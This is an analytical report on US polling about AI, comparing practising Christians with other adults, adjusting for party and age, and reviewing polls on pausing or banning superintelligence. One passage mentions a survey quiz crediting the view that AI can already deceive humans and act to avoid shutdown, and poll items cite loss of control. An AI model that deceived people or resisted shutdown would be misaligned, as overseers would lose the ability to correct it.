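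These comparisons understate the difference between practising Christians and other adults, because "all adults" includes practising Christians. If they made up a quarter of Barna's sample, 50% of the other three-quarters must have thought AI was improving the world, 12 points below the figure for practising Christians. Chance would seldom produce a gap that large between groups of about 380 and 1,130 people.

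The best-supported explanation is a real change of opinion between the surveys, because the Bible Society's own results also reversed. In 2024 the people most involved with the Bible, whom it calls "Scripture engaged", were less optimistic about AI than people who read the Bible little or not at all. In January 2026 they were more optimistic than everyone else about the benefits of using AI, according to a Bible Society release carried in K-LOVE's *New Data* (2026). Both surveys had the same sponsor and panel and took place at the same time of year, so the reversal does not depend on Barna's methods.

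That evidence has two weaknesses. The release gives no figure for practising Christians, who overlap with the Scripture engaged but are a different group. It also refers to the benefits of using AI, and a question about benefits may get more favourable answers than one about whether the good outweighs the bad. A change in the size of the Bible-reading public is a less likely explanation, because *Growth in Bible Use Reverses in 2026, but Trend Uncertain* (Chandler, 2026) reports that Bible use rose in 2025 and then fell back to its 2024 level.

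An earlier survey by Barna and Gloo found a similar pattern. In it, 28% of Christians and 39% of non-Christians were hopeful that AI could do positive things in the world, and 51% of Christians disagreed that AI was good for the Church (Barna's *How U.S. Christians Feel About AI & the Church*). It was also conducted online, with 1,500 adults, according to Christian Today's *Most Christians think AI isn't good for the Church*. But it compared all Christians, including those who never go to church, with non-Christians, so its figures are not directly comparable with those for practising Christians.

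Growing use of AI may explain why opinion changed. About one adult in ten used AI often at the time of Barna's earlier survey. By November 2025, 31% used it often or very often in their personal lives, and the share was well above that among practising Christians. People who find a tool useful tend to think better of it, but those who already liked AI may also have been the first to use it. Barna interviewed different people each time, so its surveys cannot show whether use or approval came first.

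The type of sample probably matters too. Barna recruited online with quotas, the usual method for opt-in panels, and its respondents seem unusually comfortable with AI. Only 13% of its pastors did not use AI at all, while 56% of pastors in Lifeway's telephone survey three months earlier were not using it for ministry. Some of that difference comes from the question, since a pastor who uses AI only outside ministry would count as a user for Barna but not for Lifeway.

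Results for the general public point the same way. In the Bible Society's 2026 survey, 14% of Americans agreed that AI could help them understand the Bible and 48% disagreed. Two months earlier, 30% of adults in Barna's survey had agreed with a much bolder claim, that spiritual advice from AI was as trustworthy as a pastor's. The Bible Society's respondents evidently had more opportunity to give a neutral answer, but even among those who took a side, only 23% agreed. Most Americans have also told Pew that AI should play no role in advising people about their faith.

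However, a sample skewed towards people who like technology would raise optimism in every group, so it would not by itself explain why practising Christians were more optimistic than other adults. The sample would have to misrepresent churchgoers more than other people, which could happen if online panels miss older members of congregations who avoid computers. A tendency to agree with any statement shown would not explain the difference, because it would also have raised the share of practising Christians who called AI a threat.

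Barna sorted respondents by how strongly they saw opportunity and risk in AI. Its "high opportunity, high risk" group included 19% of practising Christians, 10% of non-practising Christians and 7% of people with no faith. Younger people use AI more, but age can explain only part of this difference. The group included 20% of Millennials, who are now roughly 30 to 45, and 2% of Baby Boomers, who are in their sixties and seventies. If age alone determined the answers, and everyone except the Boomers was as likely as a Millennial to be in the group, practising Christians could reach 19% only if about 6% of them or fewer were Boomers. That is hard to believe of American churchgoers.

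Barna's risk score is also a poor measure of how worried a generation is. Barna classed only 6% of Boomers as seeing high risk, although 59% of people over 65 in Pew's surveys were more concerned than excited about AI. Barna's threshold for high risk was evidently above ordinary concern.

Differences in how surveys define practising Christians probably matter least. The Bible Society counts people as practising if they identify as Christian, attend church at least monthly and call their faith very important, according to Christianity Daily's *Practicing Christians Are Three Times More Likely Than Nominal Christians* (2025). Barna's definition is similar. A slightly different attendance requirement would reclassify some people, but it is unlikely to turn a sceptical group into an optimistic one.

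Gloo has a commercial interest in Barna's results. In 2024 Brad Hill, then its chief solutions officer, told Christianity Today that believers had a "moral imperative" to understand how they might use AI for good. In 2026, commenting on Barna's findings about Scripture, he urged pastors to choose tools "aligned to God's word", and Gloo has built safeguards for AI in religious settings. Optimism about AI suggests demand for such products, and worry about misread Scripture is a reason to buy a vetted one, so Gloo can benefit from either result. Barna still published the earlier, gloomier survey despite the partnership. Gloo is more likely to have influenced which questions Barna asked, many of which were about AI as a spiritual helper, than the direction of the answers.

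Practising Christians therefore probably became more favourable to AI than other Americans between early 2024 and late 2025, although Barna's percentages may exaggerate how favourable they are. The 2024 finding is still useful as a baseline but no longer describes their views.

### Religious worries and safety worries

Few of these figures concern AI regulation, although several are high enough that campaigners for it might want to cite them.

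| Subject | Worry | Group | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Religion | AI misinterpreting Scripture | Practising Christians | 83 |
| Religion | People losing their faith because of AI | Practising Christians | 73 |
| Religion | AI replacing pastors or spiritual leaders | Practising Christians | 72 |
| Religion | AI acting as a replacement for God | Practising Christians | 65 |
| Religion | AI's influence on Christianity | Protestant churchgoers | 61 |
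| Honest and accurate ministry | AI content contains errors and needs editing | Pastors | 84 |
| Honest and accurate ministry | Users not disclosing AI's help | Pastors | 62 |
| Unspecified | AI is a threat | Practising Christians | 57 |
| Jobs | AI will increase unemployment | All adults, January 2024 | 51 |

None of the questions is about people losing control of AI, terrorists using it to build weapons, or AI causing a catastrophe. Only one is about jobs. It comes from the Bible Society's 2024 survey, in which the youngest adults were the most worried about lacking the AI skills to keep their jobs.

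Churches and companies can address the religious worries without new laws. A church can teach its members to check what a chatbot tells them about a Bible passage, and a company can train a chatbot on sources that the church approves. The First Amendment keeps the federal government from ruling on what Scripture means. When 94% of Barna's pastors agreed that churches should provide guidance on AI, they meant guidance for their own staff and members, not government regulation. Only 4% of their churches had an official AI policy, and 79% had neither a policy nor informal guidelines.

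Among practising Christians, 83% were concerned about AI misinterpreting the Bible and 58% were positive about AI interpreting it, so at least 41% held both views. For many of them, the concern is perhaps closer to ordinary caution about a useful but fallible tool than to opposition. Three-quarters of all adults shared the concern, only nine points fewer than practising Christians, so much of it may reflect a general belief that chatbots make mistakes.

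The question closest to AI safety was whether AI is a threat, and practising Christians matched the national figure. Respondents had to decide for themselves what was under threat, which could be their job, their children's faith or the human race. Pastors were 15 points more likely than practising Christians to call AI a threat, but 94% of pastors worried about misread Scripture, so their answers may largely reflect worries about the church.

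Some religious worries could still lead to wider ones. Scott McConnell, Lifeway Research's executive director, interpreted the pastors' answers partly as concern about a "potential weakening of personhood" (Christianity Today's *Young, Educated, and Urban Pastors Are Most Likely to Use AI* (2026)). A pastor who believes a machine cannot speak for God because it is not a person might well object to machines making decisions that belong to people. The 65% of practising Christians who were concerned about AI becoming a replacement for God might also be receptive to warnings about a system more capable than any human. Church leaders have publicly drawn connections like these, but the surveys did not test whether churchgoers do too.

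Lifeway or Barna could add two questions to their next surveys at little cost, one on losing control of AI and one on mandatory safety testing. If churchgoers who worry about AI's effect on Christianity were also more likely to want testing, that would be some evidence that religious concern goes with support for regulation. The researchers would have to control for party and age, because evangelicals by belief may differ from other churchgoers in both.

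## Whether religion predicts views of AI in general-population surveys

Barna found practising Christians more favourable to AI than other adults, but churchgoers also tend to differ from other adults in party, age and race, any of which could explain the gap. To find out whether religion itself matters, researchers compare religious and non-religious people of the same party, age, sex, race and education. They can do this with a general-population survey that records religion and interviews enough people, but not with a survey of churchgoers alone.

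### How party can create or hide a religious gap

This table shows invented results from a hypothetical poll of 1,000 religious and 1,000 non-religious people, all of them Republicans or Democrats. Three-quarters of the religious people are Republicans, and three-quarters of the non-religious people are Democrats. Each figure is the percentage worried about AI.

| Invented example | Respondents | Religious | Non-religious | Gap |
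|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Republicans | 40 | 40 | 0 |
| A | Democrats | 60 | 60 | 0 |
| A | Everyone | 45 | 55 | −10 |
| B | Republicans | 50 | 40 | +10 |
| B | Democrats | 70 | 60 | +10 |
| B | Everyone | 55 | 55 | 0 |

In example A, faith doesn't affect anyone's opinion, and religious people look ten points less worried only because more of them are Republicans. In example B, religious people are ten points more worried than others in their own party, but a published breakdown by religion would show no gap.

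When religion has the same effect in both parties, the part of the gap that comes from party is

party's part = (R₁ − R₂) × (W₁ − W₂)

R₁ and R₂ are the shares of religious and non-religious people who are Republican, and W₁ and W₂ are the percentages of Republicans and Democrats who are worried. In both examples the formula gives (0.75 − 0.25) × (40 − 60), or −10 points.

Real party differences between religious groups are almost as large as the invented ones. In a July 2026 poll by Marquette Law School (2026), 66% of born-again Protestants and 20% of people with no religion would have voted for the Republican House candidate, a 46-point gap. On Pew's question, Republicans were 14 points more likely than Democrats to be more concerned than excited about AI in December 2022, and seven points less likely in June 2026. A party gap that size would therefore have made born-again Protestants about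 six points more concerned than the non-religious in 2022 and three points less concerned in 2026, even if faith had no effect on opinion.

Republicans and Democrats swapped positions on AI between 2024 and 2026. This swing could account for some of the reversal in the American Bible Society's surveys, where the most engaged Bible readers were less optimistic about AI than other people in 2024 but more optimistic in 2026.

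Party cannot explain all of the 12-point gap between practising Christians and other adults in Barna's survey. In Marquette's July poll, people who attended services at least monthly were 26 points more likely than everyone else to back the Republican. Even if the parties had differed by 24 points on Barna's question, as they did in September 2026 on whether AI's risks were "very serious", party would have contributed only about six points (26% of 24). The rest must come from religion, from some other difference between churchgoers and non-churchgoers, or from how Barna recruited its respondents.

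Religion may be one reason people become Republicans. If a church makes someone more conservative, and being conservative makes them more relaxed about AI, holding party constant leaves out that part of religion's influence. The controlled figure is useful for judging whether faith matters beyond politics, but someone who wants to know how many evangelicals are worried needs the plain percentage.

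### AI use by religion and attendance

Marquette's national polls of April and July 2026 asked which AI apps people had used in the past month. The table gives the percentage who said they did not use AI. The April figures come from Marquette Law School and the July figures from its later tables. The three attendance rows combine Marquette's narrower categories.

| Group | People, April | Don't use AI, April | People, July | Don't use AI, July |
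|---|---|---|---|---|
| Born-again Protestants | 250 | 38 | 261 | 27 |
| Mainline Protestants | 177 | 36 | 196 | 39 |
| Catholics | 170 | 38 | 177 | 30 |
| Other religions | 94 | 38 | 128 | 30 |
| No religion | 272 | 42 | 313 | 46 |
| Attend at least monthly | 326 | 34 | 342 | 28 |
| Attend less often | 372 | 37 | 418 | 35 |
| Never attend | 264 | 46 | 316 | 45 |

Attendance shows the more consistent pattern. People who never attend services were less likely to use AI than people who attend at least monthly, by 12 points in April and 17 in July. Both gaps exceed the margin of error of about eight points. Barna had also found that practising Christians used AI more than other adults. Marquette's July sample came from a probability panel, so the evidence for this pattern does not come only from volunteers.

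Results by religious preference are less stable. The gap between born-again Protestants and people with no religion was four points in April, which could easily be chance, and 19 points in July, which is unlikely to be chance. The average over the two polls is between 11 and 12 points, with a margin of error of about six. There is probably a real difference, but the July poll may exaggerate it. Results for small groups can change a lot in three months. Black respondents, for example, were five points less likely than white respondents to be non-users in April and ten points more likely in July.

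Age and sex cannot explain the July gap between born-again Protestants and the non-religious. The share of people who did not use AI ranged only from 28% to 39% across age groups, and was 34% among men and 37% among women. Even if every born-again Protestant had come from the age group that uses AI most and every non-religious person from the one that uses it least, the gap would have been 11 points.

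The difference by education is larger. About 44% of people without a bachelor's degree did not use AI, compared with 21% of graduates. But education alone could produce a 19-point gap only if the share of graduates were 86 points higher among born-again Protestants than among the non-religious.

Party explains about a quarter of the gap in AI use between born-again Protestants and the non-religious. In July, 29% of Republicans, 38% of Democrats and 47% of independents did not use AI. If religious groups differed only in politics, about 33% of born-again Protestants and 38% of the non-religious would have been non-users, a gap of five points. This estimate is based on how each group said it would vote for the House, and counts people who backed neither party as independents.

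Several of these differences together could explain more than any one of them. Testing that takes a regression, which estimates the effect of each characteristic while holding the others fixed and requires each respondent's answers rather than printed tables. Ideology would be worth including because, between April and July, the share of non-users rose from 35% to 51% among people who called themselves very liberal and fell from 47% to 35% among the very conservative. Each group had fewer than 150 people, so these figures are rough, but if some liberals were giving up AI on principle, non-use would also have risen among the non-religious.

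### From using AI to judging it

Marquette also asked whether the development of AI was "a good thing for society or a bad thing", with no other choices. The share who said bad was 70% in April, 65% in May and 70% in July. Even among people who used AI, 61% called it bad in July, compared with 86% of those who did not use it (Marquette Law School, 2026).

These figures make it possible to estimate how much the religious difference in use would matter for opinion. If users and non-users in every religious group felt the same way as users and non-users nationally, a group's share calling AI bad would be

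share = 61 + 25 × u

where u is the proportion of the group that doesn't use AI. The table applies this to the July figures and adds two estimates based on how each group would have voted. One is the expected share of non-users. The other is the expected share who think the costs of data centres outweigh the benefits, a view held by 66% of Republicans, 72% of independents and 80% of Democrats.

| Group, July 2026 | Would vote Republican | Would vote Democratic | Don't use AI, actual | Don't use AI, expected from party | Data centres cost too much, expected from party | AI is bad, expected from use |
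|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Born-again Protestants | 66 | 27 | 27 | 33 | 70 | 68 |
| Mainline Protestants | 40 | 44 | 39 | 36 | 73 | 71 |
| Catholics | 50 | 40 | 30 | 34 | 72 | 69 |
| No religion | 20 | 61 | 46 | 38 | 76 | 73 |

The last two columns are estimates, not poll results, and Marquette's full tables for the July poll would provide a direct check. The estimates are of the religious gap to expect if religion has no influence of its own. The 19-point difference in AI use between born-again Protestants and the non-religious would produce a gap of about five points in opinion, and party differences would produce a gap of about five points on data centres. With groups of this size, a single Marquette poll cannot reliably distinguish a gap of less than about eight points from no gap.

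So if a breakdown found born-again Protestants five points less negative about AI than the non-religious, that would not be evidence that faith reassures people. If the two groups gave the same answer, faith might even be making people more worried, as in example B. Without further controls, only a large gap, or a gap in the opposite direction, would be informative.

Charles Franklin, who directs the Marquette poll, told Wisconsin Public Radio that the April results on data centres showed "an awful lot of partisan agreement", which he attributed partly to doubts about AI, Urban Milwaukee reported. Majorities in both parties did agree, but the 14-point gap between Republicans and Democrats in July is large enough to produce a misleading gap between religious groups, because those groups vote so differently.

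The same problem arises with general opinions of AI. In April 2026, 61% of Democrats and 64% of independents had an unfavourable view of it, according to Fox News (2026). Among Republicans, 53% had a favourable view, so at most 47% had an unfavourable one. With these figures, the formula gives a gap of about six points from party alone, with the non-religious more negative than born-again Protestants.

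Marquette's national figures add to the evidence that Barna's survey overstated approval of AI. In April 2026, 30% of Marquette's respondents called AI's development good for society. Five months earlier, 53% of Barna's respondents had said AI was making the world a better place. The questions differ, but wording alone probably doesn't explain a 23-point gap.

Religion may matter more when a question touches directly on doctrine. In *AI and Human Enhancement*, an older Pew Research Center report, about eight in ten white evangelical Protestants thought that one use of computer chips in the brain would be meddling with nature. People can object to altering human beings in this way without fearing that an AI system will escape human control, and the figure for white evangelicals does not by itself separate the effect of their faith from that of their politics.

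### Age can work in either direction

Unlike the effect of party, the effect of age on the comparison depends on the question. Non-religious Americans are younger on average than religious ones. Semafor's *Americans see AI more negatively, poll finds* reports that in a 2026 Bentley University and Gallup poll, nearly half of adults under 30 thought AI did more harm than good, compared with nearly four in ten of all adults. The youngest adults were also the most pessimistic about jobs in the March Quinnipiac University Poll. On questions like these, their younger age would make non-religious Americans look more negative about AI.

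On Pew's question, by contrast, adults under 30 were still slightly less concerned than people over 65 in 2026, so age would make the non-religious, who are younger on average, look very slightly less worried. Age would have a larger effect in the same direction on Fox's question about protecting the public rather than promoting innovation, where old and young were 22 points apart.

The formula used for party also gives a rough estimate of age's effect. If the share of under-30s is 15 points higher among the non-religious than among the religious, and young people are 12 points more negative than everyone else, age would add about two points to the gap. If young people were 22 points less likely to want protection, age would add about three points in the opposite direction. Age is therefore a smaller problem than party on most questions, but a pollster who adjusts for party but not age could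 still mistake a generational difference for a religious one.

### Catholics

Catholics split their vote more evenly than born-again Protestants did, and their AI use was close to the national average in both Marquette polls. The share of Catholics not using AI was 38% in April and 30% in July, compared with 36% of all adults in July.

The July gap in ChatGPT use between Catholics and mainline Protestants may well be chance. In July, 46% of Catholics and 29% of mainline Protestants used ChatGPT, a gap of 17 points with a margin of error of about ten. In April, the figures were 39% for Catholics and 41% for mainline Protestants.

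The Catholic average also combines people with different politics. Among all adults in July, 54% of non-Hispanic whites and 26% of Hispanics would have voted Republican. Hispanic respondents were also more likely to use ChatGPT, by eight points in April and 12 in July. If white and Hispanic Catholics differ in the same way, a figure for "Catholics" depends partly on how many Hispanic people the pollster reached, and an English-only poll could easily reach too few.

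Marquette's tables do not separate white from Hispanic Catholics, or Catholics who go to Mass weekly from those who rarely go. Even if they did, the samples would be too small to show much. The July poll included 177 Catholics. If they split evenly into frequent and rare attenders, each group would have fewer than 90 people, and the two would have to differ by about 16 points to rule out chance.

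Catholics also need to be considered separately on trust in government, which affects whether people think Washington can regulate AI. In April, 33% of Catholics trusted the federal government to do what is right always or most of the time, compared with 24% of born-again Protestants and 11% of the non-religious. By July, Catholic trust had fallen to 20%, about the same as among born-again Protestants (21%) and still well above the non-religious (9%). Republicans' trust also fell, from 33% to 25%, so politics may explain much of the Catholic decline. Catholics who lose confidence in Washington might want less federal regulation of AI without becoming any less worried about it.

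### A survey that could settle the question

Marquette's questions about apps and about whether AI is good or bad do not mention catastrophe or superintelligence. A person can call AI bad for society because of its effect on schoolwork, jobs or electricity bills. A pollster would have to ask about the gravest risks directly, and interview far more people of each faith, to learn whether evangelicals or Catholics view them differently from other Americans.

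Surveys of the necessary size already exist. PRRI (2026) interviewed 5,469 adults on 1–18 May, all but 329 of them from Ipsos's probability panel. The sample included 869 white evangelical Protestants, 786 white Catholics, 329 Hispanic Catholics and 1,415 people with no religion. The published questions covered Trump, the Pope, national pride and the place of Christianity in American law, but not AI.

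The next table shows how large a difference must be to exceed the margin of error in one Marquette poll and in a survey like PRRI's. The calculations use the design effects implied by the published margins, about 1.15 for Marquette and 1.34 for PRRI. For groups Marquette does not report, they assume Catholics divide by ethnicity as they did in PRRI's sample. They also assume that half of Catholics attend church often and that each religious group votes as it did in Marquette's poll.

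| Comparison | Marquette, July 2026 | Survey of PRRI's size |
|---|---|---|
| Evangelicals and the non-religious | 9 | 5 |
| Frequent and rare Catholic attenders | 16 | 7 |
| White and Hispanic Catholics | 17 | 7 |
| Evangelicals and the non-religious, among Republican voters only | 15 | 8 |

The last row is the most relevant to whether religious conservatives differ from other conservatives. Only about 63 non-religious people in Marquette's July poll would have voted Republican, so a single poll could miss a ten-point religious gap among Republican voters. Marquette could easily improve on this by combining its April, May and July polls, which all asked whether AI was good or bad. If the three polls were of similar size and few people answered more than one, combining them would reduce the 15 points to about nine.

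The survey would need at least three questions on AI: whether it is good or bad for society, how likely people are to lose control of it, and whether government should prohibit superintelligence, which the question would define. For each question, researchers could run one regression with religion, age, sex, race and education, and a second that adds party affiliation. If the religious gap shrank only in the second, politics would be the likeliest link between faith and opinion.

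Black Protestants could also help separate the effect of religion from that of party, because many attend church often but Black Americans mostly vote Democratic. PRRI interviewed 370 Black Protestants, giving a margin of error of about ±6 points. If they were as relaxed about AI as white evangelicals, faith would be a plausible reason for both groups' views. If they answered more like non-religious Democrats, party would be the better explanation, although researchers would still have to account for differences in income, education and the experience of being Black in America.

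## Polls on pausing or banning superintelligence

The main pollsters who have asked about halting superintelligence have not published results by religion, so Republicans' answers are the closest available guide to religious conservatives' views. Some pollsters did not publish results for Republicans either. Among those who did, Republican support for a halt ranges from 18% to 83%, mostly because the pollsters asked about different proposals and offered different alternatives.

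### The Future of Life Institute's survey

The Future of Life Institute commissioned the largest of these polls and released it in October 2025, around the time of its statement calling for a prohibition. The public affairs firm Bryson Gillette interviewed 2,000 adults online between 29 September and 5 October, reaching them by text message and through a panel, and reported the results in *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025). The firm describes the respondents as randomly selected but does not say from what list. Its margin of error of ±2.2 points assumes a simple random sample and does not account for weighting.

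Before answering questions about "superhuman AI", respondents read the firm's description of it as systems that "significantly exceed the best human performance across virtually all cognitive tasks", with examples such as designing better AI systems and outmanoeuvring human organisations. They also read that Meta and OpenAI intended to build such systems, that supporters expected enormous benefits and that critics warned of extreme risks. The firm also described "expert-level AI", which would match skilled human experts across a wide range of tasks.

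The institute's own statement defines superintelligence slightly differently, as AI that can outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks (Hardin 2026, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*).

The table shows how respondents thought each technology should be developed. Some figures come from subtracting one published percentage from another, so they may be off by a percentage point.

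| View of all adults | Expert-level AI | Superhuman AI |
|---|---|---|
| Never develop it | 17 | 30 |
| Develop it only once it is shown to be safe and controllable | 40 | 34 |
| In between ("ambiguous") | 22 | 16 |
| Develop it through normal business processes | 12 | 11 |
| Develop it as quickly as possible | 5 | 5 |
| Not sure | 4 | 4 |

The institute's headline figure of 64% combines the top two answers on superhuman AI. Nearly half of those people wanted it never to be built, which goes further than the institute's statement. The rest wanted roughly the conditional prohibition in the statement, but the institute's announcement attributed this milder view to the whole 64%.

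Max Tegmark, the institute's president, went further and said that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". His figure counts everyone who did not choose the fastest option, including the roughly 11% of adults who were content for companies to build superhuman AI through normal business processes and the 4% who had no opinion.

In another part of the survey, respondents rated several approaches to advanced AI separately. Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) reports that 73% supported slow, heavily regulated development and 64% supported an immediate pause until the technology is proven safe, so at least 37% supported both. Only 12% opposed strong regulation.

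In separate ratings, support for an unregulated industry was also higher than the 5% who wanted development as quickly as possible. Among the 15% of the sample who scored lowest on the firm's quiz about AI, 39% supported "unrestricted development". Those supporters alone make up about 6% of adults.

Bryson Gillette did not publish the share of Republicans who favoured a pause. It did describe the political make-up of each camp, which allows a rough estimate:

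Republican support = overall support × (Republican share of supporters ÷ Republican share of all adults)

The 64% of adults who wanted superhuman AI delayed or never built were politically similar to adults overall, so Republican support for this position was probably close to 64% too. If Republicans were 38% of all adults and between 35% and 41% of that group, their support would be between 59% and 69%. Republicans made up 47% of the much smaller group that was content with normal or rapid development, which would put about one Republican in five there.

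Heavily regulated development was the most supported approach among both Republicans and Democrats. An immediate pause was not in the top three for either party or for independents.

### The polls of 2026

On 3 September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, and Representative Greg Casar, a Democrat from Texas, announced a bill on advanced AI. It would permanently ban superintelligence and pause other advanced AI development until a new federal regulator had set safety rules, according to *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sanders's Senate office.

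*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, by Sanders and Casar, defines superintelligence more broadly than the Future of Life Institute does. It covers any system that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that could easily be modified to do so, as well as any system able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. The ban might therefore apply to a system as good as an ordinary person at many tasks, even if experts still outperformed it at all of them.

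Data for Progress, a progressive polling firm, asked more than 1,300 likely voters about the proposal and released the results the following week. Common Dreams reported that 68% supported it and 25% opposed it. Support was 63% among Republicans, 72% among Democrats and 70% among independents and supporters of other parties. If a third of the sample were Republicans, the margin of error on the Republican figure would be about five or six points, so the majority is unlikely to be due to chance.

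The report in Common Dreams does not quote the question or say whether respondents heard the bill's definition or its authors' names. It does make clear that the poll asked about the pause and the permanent ban together. Respondents who wanted only one had to accept or reject both, so the 63% does not measure Republican support for either one alone.

Three weeks later, the firm that had conducted the Future of Life Institute's survey polled 1,000 registered voters about superintelligent AI, which it defined as a system that outperforms people at almost any task, such as science, strategy and persuasion. Of those polled, 58% opposed companies building it, and 61% thought humans would keep little or no control over it. Mousicos reported these results without a breakdown by party. If Republicans were a third of the sample and eight points less opposed than everyone else, as the gap in the Data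 for Progress poll would suggest, about 53% of Republicans opposed building it. If the gap were 20 points, about 45% of Republicans did.

The 58% and the 64% from 2025 come from different questions, so the lower figure is not evidence that opposition has fallen. The 64% included people who would allow superhuman AI once it was proven safe, some of whom might not say they oppose companies building it. The later question asked only for an opinion of what companies are doing, and a voter can oppose that without wanting Congress to make it illegal.

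AI Policy Institute's *AI Toplines* (2026) gives the most detailed party results, from a survey of 1,007 likely voters on web panels on 10–11 June. The institute asked whether people agreed that companies "should not build AI systems smarter than humans" until they can demonstrate control over them. It also asked people to choose between approaches to regulation, including a ban on building systems more powerful than any that now exist. The next table compares the Republican results from the various polls.

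| Poll | What would stop | Republicans in favour | Republicans against, or for the alternative | Republicans not sure | Democrats in favour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | AI smarter than humans, until companies show they can control it | 83 | 8 | 10 | 84 |
| Bryson Gillette, autumn 2025 | Superhuman AI, until shown to be safe or for ever | about 64 (estimate) | not published | not published | not published |
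| Common Dreams, on Data for Progress, September 2026 | Superintelligence for ever, and other advanced AI until a regulator sets rules | 63 | not published | not published | 72 |
| AI Policy Institute, June 2026, compared with no regulation | Any AI more powerful than today's, until research shows it is safe | 56 | 24 | 19 | 73 |
| AI Policy Institute, June 2026, compared with safety rules | Any AI more powerful than today's, until research shows it is safe | 18 | 69 | 14 | 26 |

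About 340 of the institute's respondents called themselves Republicans. The institute's published margin implies a design effect of about 1.85, so the 56% has a margin of error of about ±7 points. Republican support for a ban over no regulation may therefore fall short of a majority, but its 32-point lead is too large to be explained by sampling error.

### Why the Republican figures differ so much

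Support for a ban depended most on the alternative offered. The AI Policy Institute asked about a ban twice, in nearly the same words, and Republican support was 56% when the alternative was no regulation but 18% when it was mandatory safety measures. The institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) emphasised that majorities in both parties preferred mandatory safety standards to deregulation, not that they wanted a ban.

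A halt is also easier to accept when it is conditional. Someone who expects AI companies to solve the problem of control gives up little by agreeing that they should do so before building anything smarter than humans, but might well object to a permanent ban. National results fit this explanation. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found in September that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it, and only 30% of adults in the 2025 survey wanted superhuman AI never to be built.

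Pollsters and campaigners do not use "pause" and "ban" consistently. The AI Policy Institute called its proposal a ban, but it would have made more powerful systems illegal only "for the time being", until research proved them safe. Such a temporary measure is usually called a pause. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who signed the Future of Life Institute's call for a prohibition, described it as "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", according to Hardin. Some respondents will have reacted to the word "ban" and others to the details of the proposal, and a single percentage does not distinguish between them.

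The polls' different shares of undecided people explain much of the gap between the 63% support in the Data for Progress poll and the 56% who preferred a ban to no regulation in the institute's poll. In the institute's poll, 19% of Republicans were unsure, while only about 7% of all voters in the Data for Progress poll neither supported nor opposed the proposal. If the Republican figure was also 7%, then 68% of Republicans with an opinion supported the proposal, compared with 70% in the institute's poll. The two proposals were different, so the similarity is partly coincidental, but it suggests that opinion did not shift much between June and September.

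An older survey, covered in PC Gamer's *63% of surveyed Americans want government legislation to prevent super intelligent AI*, had even more undecided people. Of all respondents, 63% agreed that regulation should aim to prevent superintelligence, 16% disagreed and 21% did not know. The 63% matches the Republican figure on the Sanders–Casar proposal, but among people with an opinion, 80% agreed.

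The preceding question also contributed to the 83%. The AI Policy Institute had told respondents that there was "a serious risk of losing control" of AI systems and asked whether they agreed that Congress should address it. Among Republicans, 82% agreed. Then 83% agreed with the statement about AI smarter than humans, and 83% agreed with the next one, that the most powerful systems should have a guaranteed "off switch". None of the three statements mentioned a cost. Such similar results for three different demands suggest that many people simply agreed with each in turn.

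By contrast, the 2025 survey asked respondents to rate six possible benefits of superhuman AI, such as ending disease, and six risks, such as human extinction. If they did so before stating their overall position, as the order of Bryson Gillette's report suggests, the 64% is a better guide than the 83% to what people think after hearing some of the arguments. But respondents did not have to choose between a halt and losing a race with China. When Politico asked about slowing down at the risk of falling behind other countries, voters were divided.

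Naming Sanders in a question would probably lower Republican support, because Republicans would recognise him as an opponent of Trump. Data for Progress found a gap of only nine points between Republicans and Democrats, with a margin of error of six to eight points. Either the pollster did not name him, or his name mattered less than one might expect. The interviews also ended before Trump dismissed Anthropic's call for a slowdown on 13 September. A new poll naming both Sanders and Trump might find far fewer Republicans in favour.

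### Opinions formed during the interview

Few respondents probably had a settled opinion about superintelligence before a pollster defined it for them. Survey researchers sometimes call an answer made up on the spot a pseudo-opinion. The answer is sincere, but the person might give a different one a week later or if the question were worded differently. In the 2025 survey, about half of adults had thought about AI's long-term effects on society with any frequency, and superintelligence is a much narrower subject.

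Some respondents to that survey probably misunderstood one of its questions. Bryson Gillette listed the risks of superhuman AI and asked whether each was a good or bad reason not to develop it. For "potential extinction of humanity", 66% said good and 23% said bad. It is hard to believe that nearly a quarter of Americans consider extinction a bad reason not to develop a technology. Many of the 23% probably meant that extinction would be bad, and picked "very bad" from a scale that ran from "very good" to "very bad". If so, the survey understated concern about extinction, and probably about the other five risks, which 22% to 24% rated as bad reasons.

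People who knew more about AI were more cautious about it. The firm quizzed respondents on what AI can already do, and 72% of high scorers wanted superhuman AI delayed or never built, compared with 64% of middle scorers and 49% of low scorers. Low scorers leaned Republican, so Republican support for a halt could rise as people learn more.

But the quiz also counted people as knowledgeable if they said that AI could already deceive humans and take steps to avoid being shut down. People who believe this have a reason to be cautious, so some of the link between knowledge and caution is built into the quiz. Some may also come from careful readers doing better on both the quiz and the confusing scale. By contrast, daily AI users were among the groups most likely to support unrestricted development.

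Low scorers also seem to have agreed with almost anything. They most supported heavy regulation and an immediate pause, yet 39% of them also supported unrestricted development. Some must have been close to supporting opposite policies, and a pollster who had asked this group only one of the questions would have found support for whichever policy it described.

Poll respondents can also give strong answers about AI while having little interest in it. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports that 27% of 3,008 registered voters thought human extinction from AI was likely, but only 6% put AI among their two most important issues. Voters with so little interest in AI have probably not worked out whether they want a pause, a ban or a regulator.

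Pollsters could measure how firm these opinions are by asking the same people again some weeks later. Annenberg did this for opinions of AI's effect on the country and found them only moderately stable. Opinions about superintelligence are probably less stable, since people have no experience of it. The Trump administration's habit of calling AI in general "super intelligence" will make repeat interviews harder to interpret.

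### Support for a halt and support for regulation

Republicans are about as likely to support a halt to superintelligence as to say that government regulates AI too little. In a summer poll by the Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026), 58% of Republicans said there was too little regulation, 31% said the amount was about right, and 9% said there was too much. In other national polls, between 54% and 61% said there was too little. Republican support for a halt was 63% in the Data for Progress poll and 56% when the alternative was no regulation.

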